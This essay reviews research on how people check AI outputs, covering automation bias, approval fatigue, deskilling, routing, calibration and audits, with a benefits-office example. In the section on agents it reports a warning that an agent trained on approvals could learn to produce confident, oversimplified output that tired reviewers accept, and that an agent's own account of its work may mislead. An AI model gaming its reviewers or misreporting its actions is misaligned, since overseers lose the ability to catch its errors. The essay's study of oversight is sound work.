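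The same researchers ran a larger trial in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from it. The judges were harsher than the tool, the reverse of what happened in Wisconsin. When Utah judges didn't see the tool's recommendation, they required cash bail against it in 52.7% of all cases. When they saw it, the figure fell to 46.1%. The more harm one thinks unnecessary bail does, the better the decisions made with the tool look. Someone who cares mainly about preventing crime may conclude from the same data that they were worse.

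Other evidence from bail courts is less favorable to judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied would have been more accurate if they had followed an algorithm's recommendations instead of overriding them, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. These judges fail the test that most changes should be right. The other 10% did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. If caseworkers differ as much as these judges, an office that measures only the average accuracy of its overrides could abolish a check that a few staff perform well, or keep one that most perform badly.

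### Overriding a score that was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records about the family. For the highest-risk families, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

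For some time the system fed wrong data into the formula, often a zero where the family had a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers saw. Most were close, but some were far off.

The workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose real score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. These choices were sensible, because after a social worker had visited, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

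Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, even though this required a supervisor's approval. But they also overrode about a third of all mandatory labels, so the nine-point gap between 66% and 57% is a better measure of how well they could recognise mistakes than the 43% is, and that gap is fairly small.

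In this study, an "error" is a displayed score that differs from the one the formula should have produced. Even the correct score could still be a bad guide to a particular family. De-Arteaga and colleagues also couldn't vary the workers' conditions to see what helped. They point out that the workers heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records and had learned the job before the score existed. A caseworker who sees only a one-page summary has none of these advantages, and a caseworker who joined after the office installed the AI system may never have decided a claim without it.

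### What an average can hide

An overall error rate of 2% may be an average over very easy and very difficult claims. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claims are ordinary and the AI system gets 5 of them wrong. The other 100 are unlike the examples it learned from, perhaps because the claimant worked on a fishing boat and was paid in a share of the catch, and it gets 15 of those wrong. Suppose also that, in both groups, the caseworkers correct half the errors and change 2% of the right recommendations to wrong ones.

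| Claims | Wrong before the check | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 5 | 20 |
| 100 unusual | 15 | 9 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 30 |

Checking every claim does harm overall but helps people with unusual claims. If the caseworkers reviewed only those 100 claims, the office would make about 14 errors in total, fewer than with a full check or with none. But the office would have to know which claims are unusual, which is the difficult part of routing. The caseworkers would also have to catch errors as reliably in unusual claims as in ordinary ones, and unusual claims may be difficult for them too.

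The average catch rate also doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones. A respectable-looking rate of 50% could mean that caseworkers find nearly all the mistyped wages but almost none of the missing doctors' letters, so injured workers keep losing their benefits. An office that measures the catch rate should therefore measure it separately for the most harmful errors, which takes many more claims. If one claim in 1,000 contains such an error, a sample of 2,000 claims will include about two, too few to show whether caseworkers catch them.

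Some faults affect thousands of claims at once, as in Allegheny County. Suppose the office decides 1,000 claims a month, and the system gets 2% wrong for eleven months before a bad update raises this to 30% for one month. The check adds about 106 errors over the eleven good months and prevents 136 in the bad one, so the office makes about 30 fewer errors over the year. If the update had raised the error rate to only 20%, the check would have prevented 84 errors that month, and the office would have made about 22 more errors over the year than without it. A check prevents more errors than this if caseworkers report the sudden run of strange recommendations and the office stops using the system after three days. Testing a small random sample of claims every week might reveal the fault just as quickly and overturn far fewer correct recommendations.

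Finally, a caseworker can be less accurate than the AI system on average and still be right to overrule it when she knows something it doesn't. The Dane County judge heard people speak in court, while the formula used only their age and criminal record. A caseworker who learned of the doctor's advice from a phone call that nobody noted in the file should override the refusal, whatever her record on other claims. A colleague who never spoke to the claimant doesn't have that reason to override it, and a study that averages their overrides would not show the difference.

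## Why do reviewers accept wrong outputs?

Several things make reviewers likely to confirm a wrong output. Some affect the review of a single claim, such as seeing the AI system's answer before forming their own. Others build up over months, such as losing practice at deciding claims themselves. Researchers have tested some of these causes much better than others.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, usually works well for the reviewer. If an AI system gets nine claims in ten right, a caseworker who trusts it will seldom be wrong, and she avoids reading forty pages. The bias does harm when she accepts an output despite having the evidence against it in front of her.

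*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and gave every one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for what the image shows. Next to each mammogram was a suggested category, which the radiologists thought came from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

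| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is a catch rate. The middle column gives the false-override rate, because a radiologist who rated a mammogram wrongly despite a correct suggestion must have overridden it. That rate was about 18% for the very experienced group. The break-even formula implies that these radiologists would improve on an AI system only if it got more than about 28% of mammograms wrong.

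Those exact rates are unlikely to hold in a hospital, because the system made far more errors than those in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't compare these results with how the radiologists performed without AI, so it isn't clear how many of the mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have got right unaided.

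An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study that tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. They looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A caseworker may miss the doctor's letter in the same way, because nothing on the page draws her attention to it.

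The word "automation" may overstate the machine's role. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under either label. If that holds generally, a caseworker who defers to the AI system might defer just as readily to a confident colleague.

People trained to evaluate AI output can still accept wrong outputs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the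 six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If these averages cover all six cases, and the planted errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about twice as large. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped. But an office can't assume that a training day on automation bias has solved the problem.

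### Seeing the answer first

The caseworker reads the recommendation before the file. This can lead to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust too little. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. Confirmation bias can then make the problem worse, because once the caseworker expects the recommended refusal to be right, she notices and believes the evidence that supports it.

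*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how well people judge answers from an AI system that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers and was about law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that participants would know little about them and the AI would get 75% of them right.

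In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, then questioned GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have got 75% by accepting all the AI's answers. They did move less towards its answer when it was wrong. In 72 conversations, people ended up right although the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

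Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made no difference to overall accuracy, but these participants did better on questions where the AI was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4, gave another estimate, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Half of the freelancers received AI-written suggestions for what to research, which didn't improve their accuracy.

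Recchia and colleagues think that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. For example, a caseworker might read in the summary that the warehouse worker left by choice, then open the employer's letter and confirm that he resigned. But the letter would mention his resignation whether or not a doctor had advised him to stop lifting, so it supports that sentence of the summary without making the refusal any more likely to be right.

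Another possible explanation is that the AI went wrong on questions where the web also misleads people. To rule this out, the researchers would need a large group who did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They had only ten such people, who got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. But two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers and two scored near the bottom, so the group is too small to settle the question.

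### Rare errors and little time

People find it hard to keep looking for something that seldom appears, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. If a caseworker decides 14 claims a day with a system that is 98% accurate, she will see a wrong recommendation about once every three or four working days. When she accepts one, she usually won't find out, because many claimants don't appeal. To her, careful checking and quick approval seem to produce almost the same results, but quick approval takes less time.

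The evidence that reviewers become less alert when the AI is rarely wrong is less direct than the evidence for automation bias. Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters worked better with a lower-quality AI fits, but they may have done better because they learned its weaknesses, not because they stayed more alert. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unknowingly shift their threshold for flagging an image when their reading list contains more cancers than usual. If reviewers respond to the frequency of errors in this way, an experiment in which 30% of suggestions are wrong could make people look more alert than they are at work.

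Time pressure makes a full check impossible even for a reviewer who wants to do one. A caseworker who has five minutes to check an AI summary of a forty-page file can read only five pages at a minute a page. She will probably read the pages the summary mentions, which are the least likely to show what it left out. Accepting the output also tends to take less effort than correcting it, since she has to give a reason for a correction and perhaps write a new letter.

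The Pakistani trial's registry entry on MedPath lists time constraints and fatigue as factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial didn't vary them. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that the bias gets worse as people have more to think about at once. Giving people more time may not be enough, though. In the second wave of Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people could research for longer than 20 minutes, and few did.

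### Wording that sounds right

A language model can write clearly about a letter it has misread, whereas a person who explains something clearly and confidently often does so because they understand it. Reviewers who have learned to spot weak work by its clumsy wording therefore lose a useful clue. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

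It is less certain whether fluency makes experts accept more errors. Sánchez calls this concern plausible but says none of the clinical studies in his review tested it directly. The Pakistani trial planted errors in fluent recommendations, but no group of doctors received the same errors in clumsy prose, so the trial can't show how much the wording contributed.

Whether reviewers catch an error may depend more on the kind of output than on its style. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps doctors most when it marks a spot on an image, because they can check the mark by looking, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why a caseworker could catch a wrong wage in seconds and still accept a well-written but wrong paragraph on why the claimant lacked good cause to leave.

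### Losing the skill to check

The causes so far could all affect an expert on her first day with the system, but loss of skill takes longer. A caseworker who can no longer decide a claim from the file has nothing to compare the system's recommendation with.

The main field evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). According to Sánchez, the study compared 795 procedures that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 also done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

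The critics' point that the patients differed between the two periods is serious. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

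Margondai and colleagues report critics' further objections to the study. It didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon as they withdrew the scope, and doctors find less when they hurry. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a "reassuring signal".

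Three months is also a short time to forget a skill. If the decline was real, the doctors may instead have got used to the AI's prompts and looked less carefully without them. They might be able to break that habit quickly.

A 2014 study of pilots, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that automation left their manual skills mostly intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A caseworker affected in the same way could still calculate a weekly payment but would no longer notice when a doctor's letter changes the case. Evidence from older tools is more encouraging. Margondai and colleagues also cite reviews of dozens of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But the students still had to work out what to calculate, while an AI system that recommends a refusal has also done the equivalent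 of that step for the caseworker.

### When an agent keeps asking for approval

An AI agent may ask the reviewer for permission repeatedly as it works, rather than giving her one finished page to check. Suppose the office replaces its system with an agent that requests records, phones employers' payroll lines, calculates payments and drafts letters, and that it asks the caseworker to approve 30 steps per claim. With 14 claims in a seven-hour day, she gets 420 requests, or one a minute.

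Suppose a reviewer approves each of the 30 steps in a claim separately, one step in 200 is wrong, and errors occur independently. Almost every request she sees will be fine, so she has good reason to click "approve". Yet about 14% of claims will contain at least one wrong step, because 1 − 0.995³⁰ is about 0.14. Splitting the work into small approvals makes errors seem rare to the reviewer even when they affect many claimants.

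Users who get many approval requests stop paying close attention to them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". To judge a request properly, a user may need to follow the agent's plan, the tools it has chosen, the information it has passed to them and its exchanges with other software. The agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it. Its account of what it did may also be misleading.

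An agent also worsens the conflict between using a tool and overseeing it, because each objection the user raises delays her own work. For example, a caseworker with a target of 14 claims a day has to oversee the same tool she needs to meet that target.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training could make the problem worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, the next version of the agent will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. They present this as a risk rather than something they have observed.

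They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. They add that capabilities are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but some of their evidence that AI use weakens thinking is less convincing. They cite a study of 54 participants that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues treat that study as suggestive at most, because a published comment has documented problems with its analysis and reporting.

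### How developers check their agents

Software developers have worked with agents for longer than most people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and most had at least seven years of programming experience.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. Most of the checking came afterwards, when they faced a lot of code that they hadn't written and didn't know well. If they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed other parts too. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they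 used at this stage:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done. One developer read the plan and the result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several recognised that this depends on how good the tests are.
- They skimmed the code, the list of changes or the agent's stated reasons for anything that looked odd.
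- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

The last shortcut is the most worrying because it means people trust the agent most where they are least able to find its mistakes. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing their answers helps if the agents make different mistakes, but both can easily make the same one.

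Not everyone took shortcuts all the time. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where errors mattered little. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can review everything an agent does. That seems fair, but the study relied on developers' accounts of their own work and didn't measure how many errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so the shortcuts may let more errors through on longer ones.

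### Reviewers who don't go along

Experience protects some reviewers against some errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. This is more encouraging than the mammography result, though it comes from very few readers.

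Reviewers can also be too sceptical. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about people who reject an algorithm's advice as well as people who rely on it too much. The mammography experiment showed both problems, since even very experienced radiologists misjudged nearly a fifth of the mammograms that came with correct suggestions. Something similar may have happened in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial where GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors. Sánchez notes that one explanation Goh and colleagues proposed is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial didn't test this. An office that only warned its caseworkers against trusting the system could therefore raise the false-override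 rate along with the catch rate.

Most of the experiments also used artificial tasks, with planted errors and nothing at stake. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in real consultations. The researchers compared notes written by doctors with and without help from a chatbot called PreA, and couldn't reliably tell them apart. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's output. But this doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes, because accepting one wrong assessment in fifty would barely change a doctor's notes overall.

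The most reassuring evidence comes from a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez describes. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. These radiologists may have been just as prone to automation bias as those in the laboratory, but they had a good system whose marks they could check by looking at the image. A caseworker can check a wage against a payslip almost as easily, but she has to read most of the file to check whether the warehouse worker had good cause to leave.

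## How can the check be designed to catch more wrong outputs?

An office that gives every claim the same few minutes spends most of its caseworkers' time on recommendations that were already right. It could spend that time on claims where the recommendation is most likely to be wrong. It could also change when caseworkers see the recommendation and how much work it takes to correct a wrong one, and measure how many errors they catch. Researchers have tested some of these changes in large trials and barely tested others.

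### Which claims should go to a person?

A simple rule is to send a claim to a caseworker when her review would reduce the expected cost of errors by more than the review itself costs. Suppose a review takes $25 of her time and the office would pay $500 to avoid a wrong decision. Since $25 is 5% of $500, the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a wrong decision by more than 5 percentage points. A claim that the AI system has a 15% chance of getting wrong would go to her if her review would lower that chance to 5%. If the review would only lower it from 6% to 3%, the AI system would settle the claim alone.

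An office that limits the time for each review has already implicitly set a value on avoiding a wrong decision, though staff may dislike stating one. It should treat a wrongful refusal as more harmful than a small overpayment, and so send refusals to a caseworker at a lower chance of error than awards.

The rule can also be written in terms of the catch rate *c* and the false-override rate *f*. If *k* is the cost of a review, measured in wrong decisions, a claim should go to a caseworker when the system's chance of error is above

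(*f* + *k*) / (*c* + *f*)

which is the earlier break-even formula with a charge for her time. With *c* = 80%, *f* = 2% and *k* = 5%, the threshold is about 8.5%. If her time were free, it would fall to 2.4%.

In practice, many systems would use only a confidence threshold, which sends a claim to a person whenever the AI's confidence is below a fixed level. This rule doesn't account for whether the person would judge the claim better than the AI. If caseworkers also can't tell whether a quarrel with an employer amounted to good cause, sending them these claims may not help much.

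Learning to defer is a way of training a system to take both into account. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018 by including the human expert's decisions in the penalty that the system learns to minimise. The developers therefore need past claims for which they know the right answer and what caseworkers decided. Later versions choose among several experts, so an office could send medical questions to one caseworker and wage disputes to another. An office that has bought a finished AI system can train a separate rule for when to defer, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes.

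The two sides of the rule also change over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats reviewers as having limited capacity, so whether to send them a case depends partly on how many are already waiting. A claim worth reviewing when the queue is short may not be worth reviewing when forty others are waiting. Reviewers can also get better or worse, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses.

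### Two hundred careful checks or a thousand hurried ones

Suppose again that the AI system gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and that caseworkers have 100 hours to review them. The office could have them spend six minutes on every claim. With a catch rate of 50% and a false-override rate of 2%, that leaves 68 wrong decisions, as before.

Or it could spend half an hour on each of the 200 claims that the system is least certain about. Suppose these contain 60 of the 100 errors, and the extra time raises the catch rate to 80% while the false-override rate stays at 2%. The caseworkers correct 48 errors, miss 12, and overturn about 3 of the 140 correct recommendations. The other 40 errors are among the 800 claims that nobody checks, so the total is about 12 + 3 + 40 = 55 wrong decisions.

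| Arrangement | Hours | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 100 |
| Six minutes on every claim | 100 | 68 |
| Half an hour on the 200 least certain | 100 | 55 |
| Half an hour on those 200, six minutes on the rest | 180 | 50 |

The improvement comes from the extra time. If the caseworkers still caught only half the errors in the 200 claims, about 73 wrong decisions would remain, more than with the hurried check of everything. Routing is worthwhile only if they catch more than about 58%. Extra time doesn't guarantee this, since extra research made the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment more confident even in wrong answers.

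The system's uncertainty also has to indicate roughly where its errors are. If the 200 least certain claims contained 40 errors instead of 60, routing would leave about 71 wrong decisions. They need to contain at least 44 for routing to beat the hurried check.

### When the system is confident and wrong

An AI system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets about 90% of claims right when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose it reports 95% confidence on claims with a doctor's letter but gets only 80% of them right. The routing rule then uses a 5% chance of error, which is below the 8.5% threshold, and doesn't send these claims to caseworkers, although the real chance of error is 20%. If the system is less confident than it should be, caseworkers waste time on claims that don't need their review.

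An AI's confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 90% of the claims it scores at 90%. Scores can rank claims by risk without being calibrated. A good ranking is enough for an office that always reviews the 200 least certain claims, but an office that weighs error against cost also needs accurate percentages. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, examined 39 methods of estimating an AI's confidence for both properties.

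Neither property helps much if the system has missed the evidence that should have lowered its confidence. If it skipped the doctor's letter on page 31, the rest of the warehouse worker's file may point clearly to refusal, and the system will be confident. The office can partly deal with this through fixed rules, such as sending every claim with a scanned medical letter to a caseworker regardless of the system's confidence, but such rules only cover problems that someone has anticipated.

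Random audits can find problems that nobody thought of. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system gets human feedback only on the cases it sends to people, so that feedback doesn't reveal its confident mistakes. In the example, 40 of the 800 unchecked claims (5%) are wrong. If an experienced caseworker decided 100 of these 800 claims, picked at random, from the full file, she should find about five errors. At half an hour per claim, this would take 50 hours. An audit of 40 claims would take only 20 hours, but has about a 13% chance of finding no errors. Audits correct few decisions directly and are mainly useful for showing the office how many errors its threshold lets through and what kinds they are.

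The office can also use such a sample to set the threshold. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts grade AI outputs by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then uses the grades to decide which answers to release without review, while limiting the error rate among them. This avoids relying on the system's own percentages, but it takes a lot of grading. To be 95% sure that fewer than 2% of the released claims were wrong, an office would have to check about 150 at random and find no errors.

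It would also have to repeat the work when the supplier updates the system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. This is an improvement, but a hospital that uses the top score to select women for extra checks would be selecting a different group after the update. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one. Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, so not all of the lower scores were mistakes by the AI.

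### Routing when people want a human every time

Routing leaves 800 claimants without a human check, which many people would object to and the law may not allow. Giving each of those claims a six-minute review would take 80 more hours, catch 20 errors and introduce about 15, for a net reduction of only about five wrong decisions. A court might also not count such a quick review as meaningful human involvement. The office could instead send only the proposed refusals to a caseworker, much as California requires of health insurers, but wrongful awards would then go unnoticed.

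Swedish breast screening offers another compromise. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the large trial mentioned earlier, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI was used only to select which ones got a second reader.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software to score each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist with more than two years' experience read those scoring 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists looked at these marks only after reading the image without them. They could see the score throughout. The researchers told them to call back the women in the riskiest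 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

AI greatly reduced the reading workload. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings for 53,043 women in the AI group, or about 1.15 per woman, compared with 109,692 readings for 52,872 women in the other group, or about 2.07 per woman.

The final results came out in January 2026 and cover interval cancers, which show what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is within that limit. Lund University's *AI support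 in breast cancer screening* announces "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. This is close to a catch rate for the whole arrangement. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the gain didn't come from calling back many more healthy women. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, but finding them would still raise the percentage. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

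The AI group also received routing, risk scores and marks together, so the trial can't show what routing alone did. Fewer second readings presumably reduced the workload, while the scores and marks probably helped find the extra cancers. All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports smaller gains in other prospective studies. In one, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased cancer detection by about 4%. In a Korean study where one radiologist read each image, AI support increased detection by about 14%. The review advises against averaging these results because the studies addressed different questions.

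Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. England is running a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Some researchers would go further than MASAI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) discuss a study of 30,724 past examinations in Norway. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI rated as high-risk, most women would have had no human reader. Human reading would have fallen by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would have been missed.

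A benefits office rarely assigns two caseworkers to each claim, so it couldn't save time by removing one. But it could review every claim properly once and the riskiest tenth twice, which would add only 10% to the reviewing work.

AI can also select cases for a further check after people have cleared them. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial in which women were eligible if radiologists had found nothing on their mammogram but an AI score put them in the top 6.9% for risk. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have an MRI scan or not. According to Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. An MRI scan shows things that a mammogram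 doesn't, so a second person looking at the same page might not do as well. The closest office equivalent would be phoning the claimant before confirming a risky refusal.

### How much work it takes to disagree

Reviewers may let an error through if correcting it takes more effort than confirming it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each next to a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually written these figures themselves. Seven of the tables counted towards the results, and four of those seven came with a wrong figure.

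Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct figure. Those who had to type corrections accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Overall, they judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% in the other group, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for personal characteristics and time spent.

The extra work lowered both the catch rate and the false-override rate. More than half of the figures in this experiment were wrong. In an office where only a tenth of recommendations are wrong, a fall in false overrides would matter much more, so the same requirement might reduce the total number of errors. It would still do more harm than good if the errors reviewers missed were wrongful refusals.

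The kind of error affected how often participants caught it far more than the typing did. They caught 82% of figures with a typing mistake and 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors they had to catch by applying the rules for what counts as emissions. The warehouse worker's refusal is an error of this last kind.

Beck and colleagues also measured attitudes to AI a week before the task for 1,230 of the participants. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. People weren't assigned their attitudes at random, so making a caseworker more sceptical wouldn't necessarily make her more accurate. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth had no consistent effect, but the bonus was only 75 pence. People who took longer over the task tended to be more accurate after adjustment for other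 factors, which weakly supports the longer reviews in the routing example.

### Asking for a reason

An office can also make accepting an output as much work as correcting it. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tried this in a data science course at an American university (*Think Before You Accept*, 2026). Students wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, an older model. The researchers had told the model to make four of the suggestions bad; one, for example, cited made-up research. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason each time.

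| | Accepted bad suggestions | Accepted good suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 65% | 81% |
| Reason required | 41% | 86% |

This result is better than that of Beck and colleagues' experiment, because the students caught more errors without rejecting more good suggestions. One likely reason is that they had to write something whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so accepting everything was no longer the easy option. But the two experiments differed in many other ways.

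Giving reasons took longer. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two without. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some students pasted the same phrase several times. A caseworker with a queue of claims could easily learn to do the same. Her office might do better to ask which page of the file supports her decision, though Tao and colleagues didn't test this.

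### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people anchor on the first answer they see, the office can have the caseworker record her own decision before seeing the recommendation. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people made an estimate after seeing a number that could bias it. The number influenced them more when they saw it before the background information than after it. The difference was moderate, about half a standard deviation.

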